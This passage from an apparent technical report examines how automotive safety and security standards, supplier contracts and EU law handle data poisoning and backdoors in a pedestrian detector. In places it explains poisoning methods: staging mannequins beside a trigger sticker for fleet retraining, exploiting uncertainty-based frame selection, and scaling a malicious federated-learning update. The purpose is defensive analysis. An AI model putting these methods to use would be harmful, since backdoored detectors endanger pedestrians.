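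The disagreement also affected the revision of IEC 61508. Ladkin proposed turning two of its recommendations on security analysis into requirements, while a competing proposal would have excluded security analysis from the standard.

An unlisted assumption can also pass from one organisation to the next. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, sets no security requirements in a safety specification and leaves the threat analysis to whoever builds the final application. The compliance tests are based on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms are already secure enough. This is a reasonable way to limit a specification if the builder knows about the assumption and can check it.

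### Why the labelling office falls outside

Ladkin quotes a version of clause 4.2 from shortly before publication, in which the countermeasures create a protected environment "for operations of the safety functions". For emergency braking, they might include signed updates, a filter between the car's internet connection and its brakes, and a locked diagnostic port. Even if they all work perfectly, the attacker in the running example never has to get past them, because the labeller finished work before there was a braking system to operate. Once the car is on the road, the same countermeasures would also stop anyone from altering the backdoored weights.

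The report's definition is arguably broad enough to include the labelling office, the supplier's training computers and the publisher of the pretrained model. On that reading, the safety team would be assuming effective security in places that the carmaker does not run and may not know about. The assumption would also have to be true of the past, because better access controls at the contractor would not repair images it has already delivered.

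BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists several of these assumptions as common mistakes. It warns that every software-based system depends on other systems outside its designers' control, so no security boundary is perfect. Teams that work in isolation cannot verify each other's assumptions and tend to assume the best. BSI also considers it unrealistic to keep a safety system unchanged behind a security shield that adapts to new threats.

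The equivalent specification for machinery has a similar gap. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) focuses on deliberate malicious actions, but it does not cover security requirements for the design of devices used in a safety-related control system. If a factory bought a camera that stops a robot when a person comes near, the specification would help the factory protect the camera from intruders, but another standard would have to cover the camera's training.

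### Two processes that exchange findings

Car manufacturers mostly use the second arrangement. Part 2 of ISO 26262 requires an organisation to maintain communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity, and an informative annex suggests what the two should exchange. ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement on the security side, and ISO lists both safety and security teams among that standard's intended users.

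The safety team tells the security team which hazards it has identified. For example, a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian could kill someone, and the security team treats that outcome as damage an attacker might cause. LDRA's *ISO SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity* explains that the security standard takes its safety impact ratings from ISO 26262, so both teams grade injuries the same way. The security team, in turn, tells the safety team about threats, such as tampering with the pedestrian detector. The teams also tell each other about changes, since a security patch might slow the detector and a new sensor might give an intruder another way in.

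This arrangement is practical because each team can keep its own experts and methods. BSI reports that specialists around the world want ways to connect the two disciplines without changing existing working practices. The standards committees are also divided this way. Schoitsch (2022), in *Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*, describes separate working groups starting to revise ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434, with a task force to harmonise the cybersecurity work of several groups.

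Safety and security teams can share only what somebody has noticed. A dormant backdoor causes no failed test for the safety team to report and no alarm for the security team to investigate. If neither team asks about the office that labels the training data, they can follow their communication process correctly and still exchange no information about that office.

The safety team can also misread a security finding. Suppose a security engineer does consider the contractor, but rates the risk as low and accepts it because an attack on the labels would be difficult. The safety team sees "low risk" and does nothing more, although the rating does not show that the labels are sound. The two standards share a scale for injury severity but not for likelihood.

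A joint review would reduce both problems. BSI's code of practice *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, 2018) suggests one at a suitable point in development for organisations that separate responsibility for safety and security. For the detector, a good time would be just before the release gate, when the supplier has fixed the weights but the carmaker has not yet approved them. The reviewers could ask, for each piece of safety evidence, who had been able to change it.

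### One safety case that includes security

BSI's 2018 code recommends that every safety case include evidence that the organisation has adequately managed security risks. The code, whose technical authors include Bloomfield and Bishop, applies an approach called security-informed safety to vehicles. It adds several topics to an ordinary safety case, including the integrity of the supply chain, threats to the independence of safety barriers, and the trustworthiness and provenance of the evidence.

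Provenance is especially important for a backdoor. In an ordinary safety case, the detector's high test score supports the claim that it finds people. In a security-informed case, that score counts for much less until the carmaker has shown that the people who could edit the training labels could not also edit the test labels. Part of the detector's case might contain these claims:

- **The labels match the images.** The evidence is a second set of labels for a sample, made by people who do not work for the contractor.
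- **Nobody could change labels without leaving a record.** The evidence is the access logs and signed revisions.
- **The pretrained model is the one its publisher released, and the supplier has examined it for backdoors.** The evidence is a matching hash and the results of the scans, with their known miss rates.
- **The attacker could not have prepared for the release tests.** The evidence is the carmaker's separate control of the verification data.

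None of this evidence would prove that the 100 images are absent. But if any of it were missing, the safety argument would have a visible gap, which a reviewer would have to accept or reject.

Bloomfield and colleagues also give a business reason to combine the work, arguing in a 2016 article that companies do not want to pay twice for assurance or discover a conflict between safety and security so late that they have to redesign the system. They have run hazard and operability studies with added security guide words and security specialists on the team. In such a study of the detector's labels, a security specialist would be more likely than a safety engineer to ask what happens if someone always leaves out the same kind of box.

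A combined case can still rest on unsupported claims, because in the notation BSI describes, a claim made without justification becomes an assumption. A busy team could write "the labels have not been tampered with" at the bottom of the diagram, mark it as an assumption and continue, which would bring back the first arrangement in a longer document. BSI acknowledges that such cases can run to thousands of pages, so a reviewer might miss the assumption. The evidence also goes out of date faster, because attackers acquire new methods. The case would describe the car's defences in detail, so the carmaker would have to restrict who reads it, leaving fewer outsiders to find its mistakes.

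For dormant faults, the combined case is still the best of the three, because it makes the history of the evidence part of the safety argument. The two teams can stay separate, keep their own processes for most of the work, and contribute to one case, as long as somebody checks that every assumption about security has an owner.

### What security rules require for poisoning

A safety team that relies on security evidence needs to know what the security rules cover. UN Regulations 155 and 156, on cybersecurity and software updates, already apply to carmakers. Schoitsch describes them as requiring a security management system that covers the whole supply chain. This requirement gives the carmaker a reason to examine the labelling contractor but doesn't specify what to look for.

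Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act more specifically requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pretrained components. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Like Article 10, Article 15 will affect cars only indirectly.

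The words "unauthorised third parties" fit the running example poorly, because a bribed labeller has permission to edit labels. A supplier might argue that the labeller was therefore authorised. The better reading is that permission to label pictures does not include permission to sabotage a detector. The part of the article on data poisoning also does not depend on how the attacker got access.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing a standard to support Article 15(5). Their draft, prEN 18282, treats data poisoning and model poisoning separately and gives measures of all five kinds for each. It also has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning. Its definition of model poisoning includes manipulation of training processes, so it would cover the malicious loss code described in the previous section. Conventional IT security is out of scope and left to other standards.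 If an intruder steals a password and edits images in the supplier's storage, prEN 18282 covers only the changes to the images.

The draft went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 and may change before its planned publication on 12 January 2027. It is not yet a harmonised standard, so following it gives a provider no legal presumption of meeting the Act. Nor does it guarantee protection against all attacks. Providers may replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable with other measures if they justify the choice. That flexibility is sensible because backdoor scanners are so unreliable, but two suppliers could comply with very different amounts of checking.

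ETSI EN 304 223, which became a European standard around the start of 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its principles include securing the development infrastructure, securing the supply chain and documenting data and models. IEC 62443-4-1, from 2018, covers secure development of products for industrial control systems. It requires developers to model threats, protect the development environment and set security requirements for third-party components. These requirements are useful for training tools and downloaded models, but the standard was written for conventional software and has none specific to training data.

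| Rule | Training data | Pretrained models | Training infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Named | Named | Not named |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Covered | Covered | Training processes covered, ordinary IT excluded |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Covered | Covered through the supply chain | Covered |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Only if the developer chooses to include it | Covered as outside components | Covered as the development environment |

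The three standards in the table do not base the depth of these checks on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Unless the safety team asks for more, a supplier could give the labels for an ASIL D braking function the same protection as those for a parking aid.

### The detector in both processes

Suppose the carmaker and the supplier use the second arrangement, and every team competently does what its own standard emphasises. The carmaker's safety team identifies the hazard, a car that fails to brake for a person, and everyone agrees that this is the team's job.

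The carmaker's security team identifies threats to the vehicle, such as a false update or an intruder on the car's internal network, but label tampering happens two companies away. The supplier's security team will list label tampering if it counts the training images as an asset, though a team used to protecting office computers may count only the storage server. The safety teams will consider bad labels, but probably as honest mistakes. So quite possibly nobody lists a bribed labeller as a threat to braking.

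The safety engineers then require the dataset's labels to be accurate, complete and representative under ISO/PAS 8800, while the security engineers require access controls and hashes. Both use the word "integrity". A security engineer may check integrity by confirming that no file has changed since delivery. But prEN 18282 defines it as accuracy and completeness, a definition taken from an information security standard. If an authorised labeller enters a false label, the file check won't detect it, even though the label violates that definition. Each team could see the other's requirement for "data integrity" and conclude that the other was checking for false labels.

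The same thing can happen when the teams accept the remaining risk. The safety manager approves a case that assumes honest labels, and the security manager accepts the small chance of an attack on the contractor. Each decision is defensible, but neither manager has accepted the risk that a pedestrian dies because of a poisoned label. BSI's 2018 code recommends making accountability for security-informed safety traceable to the board, which would at least identify who has to decide whether to accept that risk.

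| Task | Safety team | Security team | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the missed pedestrian as a hazard | Leads | Uses the result | Safety |
| Identify attacks on the finished car | Uses the result | Leads | Security |
| Identify deliberate false labelling | Thinks of mistakes | Thinks of intruders | Neither |
| Keep stored images unchanged | Requires data integrity | Requires data integrity | Both |
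| Control the training tools | Qualifies them | Protects them | Both |
| Search the weights for a backdoor | Tests performance | Tests the car's connections | Neither |
| Accept the combined risk | Accepts its own part | Accepts its own part | Neither |
| Reopen the case after a supplier's breach | Waits for a design change or a failure | Contains the breach | Neither |

The table is a judgement about where the work would probably fall, and a well-run company may already have filled some of the gaps. Tasks that both teams claim are the smaller problem because they usually lead to duplicated effort, although each team may also leave the details to the other. Someone has to assign the four tasks that neither team claims by name. The supplier's machine-learning engineers are the obvious choice to search the weights for backdoors, but they need an instruction from someone who can delay the release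 if they find one.

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that 18 months after the cars go on sale, the contractor reports that an outsider had been using a labeller's account during the project. The security team closes the account, confirms that the intruder has no access to current systems and ends the incident. The safety team does not reopen its case, because the car's design has not changed and no failures have been reported on the road. Nobody has checked which images were handled through the account, or which cars use weights trained on them.

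IEC's machinery specification has an annex on events that should prompt a new security risk assessment, and prEN 18282 has a clause on when to repeat security tests. The carmaker could adopt a similar rule for safety, so that a breach at any company that handled the images, the pretrained model or the training tools reopens the safety case until someone shows that the detector is unaffected. BSI's 2025 guide advises investigators to consider fault, failure and malicious action in parallel, and to respond without waiting to learn the cause.

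If the investigation finds the sticker, the teams will probably disagree about what to publish. BSI's 2018 code notes that safety engineers usually publicize hazards so that others can act on them, whereas security engineers tend to withhold a vulnerability until they have a solution. Publishing a picture of the sticker would show anyone how to make the cars miss pedestrians, but publishing nothing would leave drivers relying on emergency braking that at least one attacker can already defeat. The carmaker could warn drivers not to rely on it without revealing the trigger, but it needs to decide in advance who has the authority to issue that warning.

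## Agreements between data, model and system suppliers

The carmaker can give an unclaimed task to one of its own engineers, but it has no authority over the labelling contractor, which works for the supplier. The publisher of the pretrained model may never have heard of the carmaker or the supplier. The carmaker's influence comes mainly from its contract with the supplier, where it can set requirements and insist that the supplier pass them on.

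### The two interface agreements

Clause 5 of ISO 26262-8 requires a development interface agreement when a customer and a supplier share the development of a safety-related part. The agreement is meant to set out each party's roles and responsibilities (ISO, 2018). The clause applies at every level of the supply chain, including subcontractors of subcontractors. Before choosing a supplier, the customer must also evaluate whether that company can develop parts of comparable complexity and integrity level.

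Applied FuSa's podcast episode *Development Interface Agreement* (2025) lists eleven things this agreement must contain. The customer and supplier name their safety managers, list the safety activities each will perform, assign responsibility for every activity, and agree on any activities they will omit or change. They also specify what information they will exchange and which processes, methods and tools they will use to work together. The remaining items are target values for hardware failures, who validates the safety of the finished vehicle, how the supplier's work will be assessed, a plan for the assessment report, and permission for the customer's auditor to visit the supplier.

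According to Applied FuSa, many agreements are just tables of documents with a company's name beside each. For the detector, such a table might list "supplier" beside the training dataset. The standard requires a list of activities, which would show that people outside the supplier draw the boxes.

The security counterpart is the cybersecurity interface agreement. According to ISO's (2021) summary, Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers how customer and supplier assign responsibility for security activities. *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (Wilson, 2022) lists the agreement's contents: contacts, activities and who performs them, agreed changes to those activities, documents to produce, information to share, milestones, and how long the agreement applies. The standard also requires the two companies to define when security support ends and, if someone finds a vulnerability that needs managing, to agree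 on who does what.

*Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), published by the German automotive industry association (VDA), includes a model agreement. For each document that ISO/SAE 21434 calls for, it lists who is responsible, who approves, who supports and who only needs to be informed. In most rows, the supplier delivers a summary and lets the customer read the full document on site. This protects trade secrets, but a summary of the labelling process is unlikely to reveal that one employee could delete bounding boxes unnoticed.

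### Suppliers who sign nothing

Both agreements require a supplier who knows about the project and is willing to sign. If a developer collects photographs from the web, the people who took them do not know that their photographs are being used to develop a car. On a crowd-labelling platform, thousands of people may each work for a few minutes under the platform's general terms. The publisher of a public model offers a licence, usually with a disclaimer of all warranties, and has no reason to negotiate with users.

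ISO 26262-8 exempts some off-the-shelf software, such as operating systems and software libraries, from the agreement. The exemption applies only if the customer qualifies the software under a separate clause or its developer built it under ISO 26262 for use in unspecified products. A public image model would rarely have been built under ISO 26262, and it would be hard to qualify without a specification to test against.

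ISO/SAE 21434 is more realistic because it does not assume that the developer of an open-source component followed the standard. The company that builds the component into a larger system, called the integrator, must collect the available documentation and decide whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the integrator must identify the missing security work and do it. For the pretrained model, the detector supplier therefore does the work that the publisher has not agreed to do.

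The labelling contractor could sign an agreement, but the supplier may never ask for one. ISO notes that the safety clause is not relevant to purchases that give the seller no responsibility for safety. A supplier who orders labels as an ordinary office service could therefore conclude that no agreement is needed, because the order does not mention safety. The security standard has a similar gap because it excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers. A labelling platform is such a system, although a careful supplier could still protect it as a development tool.

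ISO/PAS 8800 does not obviously fill these gaps, because none of the clause titles ISO lists for the 2024 draft is about supplier agreements. *The road to reliable collaboration*, by the automotive software company Elektrobit, suggests using an interface agreement to record assumptions about working with an open-source community. The detector supplier could do the same for the pretrained model. The record would not bind the model's publisher, but the carmaker would see from it that nobody upstream had promised anything.

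Practitioners disagree about how many companies should share one agreement. Sii Poland's *The Cybersecurity Interface Agreement (CIA) and why you need one* (2026) recommends a separate agreement for each pair of companies, to avoid ambiguity about who owes what to whom. Applied FuSa sees advantages in an agreement that also divides work among the suppliers. Separate agreements are easier to enforce, but they make shared sources harder to spot. If the carmaker buys two detectors for redundancy and both suppliers use the same labelling contractor, neither agreement will show the overlap, so the carmaker needs a list of subcontractors from both suppliers.

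### Components developed without a known customer

Suppliers often develop a part before they have a buyer. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context, and Semiconductor Engineering explains that its developers do not fully know the final application when they deliver it. The developers write down assumptions about how customers will use the part and design it to fit them. The integrator then confirms that the assumptions hold in the actual product. ISO/SAE 21434 has a similar procedure for security.

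A supplier that offers its pedestrian detector to every carmaker might assume that the camera is between 1.2 and 1.6 metres above the road, that the braking function operates below 60 km/h, and that a second sensor also detects obstacles. The carmaker can check these assumptions by measuring the camera's height and reading its own design documents. If an assumption is false, the supplier or the carmaker has to change something.

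The chipmaker NXP argues that interface agreements add little for parts that customer and supplier do not develop together. That is reasonable for a general-purpose chip, but a carmaker that accepted it for a detector would have no say in how the supplier protected its training labels, because the labelling would be finished before the two companies met.

The supplier's list may also include the assumption that nobody tampered with the training data. An assumption about the camera's height concerns the product the carmaker is building, but tampering would have happened earlier, at a company the carmaker may not be able to name. Testing the finished car will not confirm that the data was untouched, and the supplier may sincerely believe it was and still be wrong, as in the running example.

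Calling the statement an assumption also gives the work of confirming it to the wrong company. The integrator should confirm assumptions about use because it controls the use. The supplier chose the contractor and the pretrained model, so the supplier should make a claim about the data and provide evidence for it. The carmaker can then ask for narrower claims that an auditor could check, like those in the combined safety case described earlier. For example, the supplier might claim that two people labelled every image independently, that a third settled any disagreement, and that the supplier kept the original photographs and every version of the labels.

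Both claims could be true of a poisoned dataset, for example if the attacker altered the photographs before anyone labelled them. But an auditor could verify them, which nobody can do for the broader statement.

### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act makes part of this practice a legal duty. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. AI models were added to this list recently. OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024) notes that Recital 88, which explains the duty, mentions inputs for model training, retraining and testing. The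 duty would probably cover a labelling service.

The duty does not apply to third parties who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. A public network that only recognises objects in images is probably not general-purpose, so its publisher would be exempt. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Commission guidelines treat a licence as free and open-source only if it lets users access, use, modify and redistribute the model, though it may include reasonable safety restrictions. A publisher who forbade redistribution would therefore lose the exemption. The detector supplier could not avoid the Act by releasing its product as open source, because Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that the general open-source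 exemption excludes high-risk systems.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act helps the carmaker less than Articles 10 and 15. When the Commission writes vehicle rules on AI, it must take into account the section containing Articles 10 and 15, but not the next section, which contains Article 25. The Article 25 duty could apply if the supplier sold the same detector for a city's traffic-light controller, because the Act counts safety components in the management of road traffic as high-risk. Even then, the duty would not begin before 2 December 2027.

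Article 25(4) describes agreements between the provider and each supplier, but Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a provider cannot sign with a company that it cannot identify or that does not know where its product has gone. Schnurr proposes that each company instead use its existing contracts to request information from its own suppliers and pass the answers on. The legal duty would apply only to companies that have a contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms.

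The proposal would be workable and would protect small suppliers from large numbers of requests. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might benefit from narrower duties. Under the proposal, the labelling contractor would have no direct duties to the provider of the traffic-light controller, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act covers little of what happens further up the supply chain.

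Passing information from company to company also takes time. If a subcontractor of the labelling contractor discovers a breach, and the news must pass through three contracts that each allow 30 days to inform the next company, the carmaker might not hear about it for 90 days. The carmaker can avoid most of this delay by also requiring every company in the chain to report breaches to it directly.

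### Product liability from December 2026

An injured pedestrian is not a party to these contracts and needs a claim that does not depend on them. The EU's 2024 product liability directive (Directive 2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving negligence. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to cars already on the market by then.

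A car was always a product, so the change matters most for the detector supplier, which may deliver only software. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the carmaker, and the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but no contract can exclude the pedestrian's claim.

The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person when a defect and a third party's action together cause the injury. The carmaker therefore could not pay less because somebody else put up the sticker that triggered the backdoor. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but a backdoor from the training data already existed then.

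A better defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The carmaker might cite the poor record of backdoor scanners. This argument would be unconvincing if the defect were 100 missing boxes, which a second set of labellers could have found, but more plausible if it were well-executed clean-label poisoning.

Liability is less certain further up the supply chain. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who published the pretrained model would not be liable under it. A manufacturer who builds such software into a product remains liable for that product. It is unclear whether a set of labelled images counts as a component, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The supplier may therefore be able to recover money from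 the labelling contractor only if their contract provides for it.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For the detector, it would name the pretrained model, the datasets, the labelling contractor and the software, with the version of each. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. The blog post *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) lists seven kinds of component that an attacker could target, including the pretrained model, the data for further training, and the benchmarks that developers use to evaluate the result.

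Like the build records described earlier, this kind of list is most useful after someone finds a problem, because the carmaker can identify the affected cars without writing to each supplier. Comparing the lists for two supposedly independent detectors could also show that both started from the same model.

In the running example, the bill of materials would accurately describe the dataset as 1,000,000 street images from a named contractor, but it would not show that 100 people were missing their bounding boxes. A bill of materials also depends on what each company knows and chooses to declare. The supplier can list the pretrained model but may be unable to list the web images the publisher used to train it.

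A name is also weak evidence of origin. Hemingway mentions a malicious repository on Hugging Face that posed as an OpenAI release and had 244,000 recorded downloads before its removal. A developer who downloaded it could have listed it in good faith under the wrong publisher. The entry therefore needs a hash checked against one from the real publisher.

### A division of tasks for the detector

The following table divides seven tasks among the five parties in the running example, with a separate company taking the photographs. The division is illustrative, and no standard prescribes it.

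| Task | Data collector | Labelling contractor | Pretrained model publisher | Detector supplier | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Records the source of each photograph | Records who drew each box | May describe its data publicly | Combines the records and lists the model version | Checks a sample |
| Access control | Limits who can edit photographs | Gives each labeller a separate account | No agreed duty | Protects stored data, weights and tools | Controls the verification data |
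| Screening data | Rejects photographs of unknown origin | Has two people label each image | No agreed duty | Compares labels with a second model | Sets the depth of checks by integrity level |
| Scanning models | None | None | No agreed duty | Scans the downloaded model and the finished detector | Has another team repeat the scan on the version for the car |
| Breach notice | Tells the supplier and carmaker | Tells the supplier and carmaker | May post a public warning | Watches for public warnings and tells the carmaker | Reopens the safety case |
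| Retraining | Replaces suspect photographs | Relabels suspect images | No agreed duty | Retrains the detector and repeats the tests | Approves the new version and updates the cars |
| Evidence | Keeps the original files | Keeps logs and admits auditors | May publish hashes | Assembles the evidence | Decides whether it is sufficient for release |

A supplier that uses a free model has to provide whatever the model's publisher does not, and should count that work as part of the model's cost. The agreement should state who pays for retraining, because a supplier who has to pay for a new dataset may be slow to report that the old one is suspect. The duties to report breaches and give access to records should last as long as the cars are on the road, even if the contractor worked for only three months.

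### Who should answer for the fault

Many people in the industry would hold the integrator responsible for everything. Packt's *Acquisition and integration of supplier components* states that a company that integrates a component takes on its security risks. Sii Poland warns suppliers that the carmaker will hold them accountable even for their subcontractors' work. Holding the integrator responsible has clear advantages for the public. An injured pedestrian can claim against a company that is easy to find, is able to pay, and decides whether to release the car. The carmaker also has more reason to check how the labelling office works if it can't shift the blame there.

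The opposing argument is that the carmaker cannot prevent a fault in an office it has never visited, whereas the contractor can do so fairly cheaply. Suppose the contractor sends every image to two randomly chosen labellers and one takes a bribe. The other would draw most or all of the 100 missing boxes, and whoever settled the disagreements would restore them without needing to realise that there had been an attack. To get the same protection later, the carmaker would have to obtain the million photographs and pay for the labelling again.

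Making the contractor liable for the full cost of a recall may not make it careful, because a company that earned €300,000 from the labels cannot pay to recall 200,000 cars. The contractor is more likely to respond to a contract that pays for double labelling and lets an auditor confirm that it happens.

The two positions are compatible because answering for an injury and preventing it are different responsibilities. The carmaker should be accountable to the pedestrian and responsible for the decision to release the car. Each preventive task should belong to the company that can do it most directly. That company should have a written duty to do the task and should provide evidence that the carmaker can inspect. If nobody upstream will accept a task, the company that chose the input should take it on. For the public model, that company is the detector supplier.

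Sometimes the evidence does not exist, because the publisher kept no records or the photographs came from the web. The supplier can then choose a different pretrained model or train its own, and the carmaker can add a safeguard that does not depend on the same data, such as the radar described earlier. If neither company will pay for any of these measures, the carmaker should not release the detector for emergency braking.

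## Where development ends: field data, retraining and online learning

A carmaker may replace an approved detector within months. Its cars film streets that the supplier never photographed, and the supplier can train the next version on those recordings. Other systems keep learning while they run. An attacker can corrupt either kind of learning after the product has gone on sale, which makes it less clear that the poisoning is a development fault.

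The classification affects who looks for the problem. Safety teams search for development faults before release, while security monitoring teams usually handle attacks on a product in use.

### Three tests for a development-time attack

Engineers could draw the line in any of three places:

- **Data test:** the attack is development-time if the attacker corrupted the data before the product went on sale.
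- **Weights test:** it is development-time if the weights changed before that version of the model went into use.
- **Gate test:** it is development-time if somebody verified and approved a fixed version of the model after the corrupted data went in and before anyone used it.

All three place the fault in the running example in development. The labeller deleted the boxes before the cars went on sale, training changed the weights before any car had the detector, and the carmaker approved the result. The 2004 taxonomy's division between development faults and faults that arise in use also works well here, but it becomes harder to apply when a supplier keeps training the product after sale.

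### Recordings staged for the fleet

Suppose the carmaker has sold 200,000 cars and collects recordings from them. An attacker no longer needs to bribe a labeller, because they can put dressed mannequins beside the sticker at the roadside and wait for cars to film them. The labellers will correctly draw no boxes around the mannequins, and the next detector may learn that a human shape beside the sticker is not a person. This would be clean-label poisoning, and the attacker would not have to break into anything. It might fail, since the detector could learn to recognise mannequins instead, but the sticker is probably easier to learn.

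The way a fleet selects its recordings can help the attacker. Cars film far more than they can upload, so a carmaker might ask for scenes in which the detector was uncertain. In an invented example, the supplier keeps one frame in a thousand overall but half of the frames that show a mannequin. The attacker then needs about 200 filmed frames to get 100 into the training set, compared with about 100,000 if frames were selected randomly at the same overall rate.

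The data test classifies this as an attack on a product in use, because the cars were already on sale. The weights test and the gate test both classify it as a development-time attack on the next version. That classification is more useful because the carmaker will have approved the new detector, and its fixed weights will contain the same backdoor in every car.

Retraining therefore brings back the original problem, with data from a less trustworthy source. The contractor had a contract and a list of employees, but anyone can stage a scene on a public road. The attacker can also buy one of the cars, test the sticker after each update and stage more scenes if the sticker doesn't work. If each monthly release had an independent 1% chance of containing a working backdoor, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 11%.

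Field recordings can also expose a backdoor. ISO/IEC suggest using reported incidents to extend the scenarios that developers test. A recording in which the detector missed a real person beside the sticker would be the best evidence the carmaker could get. LHP Engineering Solutions says that ISO/PAS 8800 treats field monitoring data and training data as separate types of dataset. This separation is worth keeping because a supplier can safely add a suspicious recording to its investigations on the day it arrives, but should screen it before training on it.

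### Re-approval after a change

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a retrained AI system to be re-approved before it is redeployed. Clause 14 covers measures during operation, and ISO's 2024 draft has subclauses on collecting field data (14.7) and on evaluation and continuous development (14.8). The last part of 14.8 deals with retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the clause as requiring continuous monitoring, a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation.

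Clause 14 also has a subclause on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. This gives the carmaker a reason to check whether an old assumption, such as "our images come from a known contractor", still holds once the fleet supplies the images. Deliberately corrupted field data does not appear in any of the clause's headings, so the carmaker may have to raise the issue itself.

IEC 61508 has its own measures for modifications, and ISO/IEC consider how they apply to AI. Engineers analyse the impact of the change, reverify the changed module and any other affected modules, and run regression tests. Whether they must revalidate the complete system depends on the impact. ISO/IEC add that developers should plan for foreseeable changes, for example by writing a protocol for changing the model.

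These measures suit programs in which an engineer can change one module and show that the others still work, but a neural network has no such separation between its parts. ISO/IEC acknowledge elsewhere in the same report that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. A supplier who adds 20,000 images of cyclists should therefore retest the whole detector, including its performance on pedestrians.

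The guidance on modifications is also limited to "Class I" technology, to which existing safety standards apply. ISO/IEC put a camera network much like the pedestrian detector in Class II. The carmaker can still use the list of measures, but following it does not establish that the retrained detector is safe.

Many companies may not have reached this point. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed 12 industry professionals, two thirds of whom worked in Sweden. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations were not formally applying it. Frequent releases increase the burden of verification, and the interviews suggested that this burden led people to take shortcuts.

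After six more interviews, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld rated data management as highly suitable for automation with AI tools. They kept a role for humans, though possibly only as supervisors who step in when needed. Automation would save a lot of work on fleet recordings, but fewer people would look at the images at the stage where a staged scene enters the data. A person might find a row of mannequins beside the same sticker odd.

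### Federated learning

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the detector on its own recordings and sends back only the resulting weights. A server averages the weights from many cars to make a new shared model. The images stay in the cars, which protects the privacy of the people recorded. But the supplier cannot check the images or their labels, so it cannot use the data-screening methods described earlier.

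Let $G$ be the current shared model, $L_i$ the copy trained by car $i$, and $n$ the number of cars in a round. In a simple version, the server computes

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - G)$$

An attacker who controls one car and wants the shared model $G$ to become $X$ can send $L_a = G + n(X - G)$, where $n$ is the number of cars in the round. The server divides this change by $n$, so the new model ends up close to $X$ as long as the other cars' changes are small. With 100 cars in the round, the attacker multiplies the desired change by 100.

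Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues demonstrated this method in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). An attacker selected for a single round could make the shared model 100% accurate on the attacker's own task. In one image classification experiment, that task was to label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds.

The server can limit the size of the change it accepts from each car. If the limit is $c$ and the server averages changes from $n$ cars, one car can move the average by at most $c/n$ per round, so the attacker needs more cars or more rounds. The limit also reduces the influence of honest cars that have seen something rare and important. Some systems encrypt the individual changes so that the server sees only their sum, which makes it harder to find the car that sent a malicious change.

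The weights test and the gate test can give different results for federated learning. Suppose the server sends the new average to the cars after every round and they immediately drive with it. The weights test classifies a poisoning attack here as development-time, because the weights changed before that version went into use. The gate test classifies it as an attack on a product in use, because nobody examined the model first.

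The carmaker can change that answer through its release process. Each car can drive with the last approved detector while it trains another copy in the background. After many rounds of training, the supplier freezes the shared model, tests it and asks the carmaker to approve it. The attack then counts as development-time under the gate test, and the carmaker has a chance to find the backdoor before it can hurt anyone.

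### Models that learn during use

The best-known example of users corrupting a deployed AI system is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft suspended it within a day. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft had added filters and stress-tested it with a small group of users. The company blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a "specific vulnerability", but did not say what that was, according to The Next Web (2016).

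The public account of Tay does not establish that its learning was poisoned, although people often cite it as an example. Users may have changed the model's weights, filled a store of past conversations, or found a feature that made Tay repeat their words. Classifying the incident by the weights test requires knowing which of these happened. The gate test does not require this, because the hostile messages affected what Tay posted without anyone approving a new version in between. The vulnerability may still have been an ordinary development fault, present at release.

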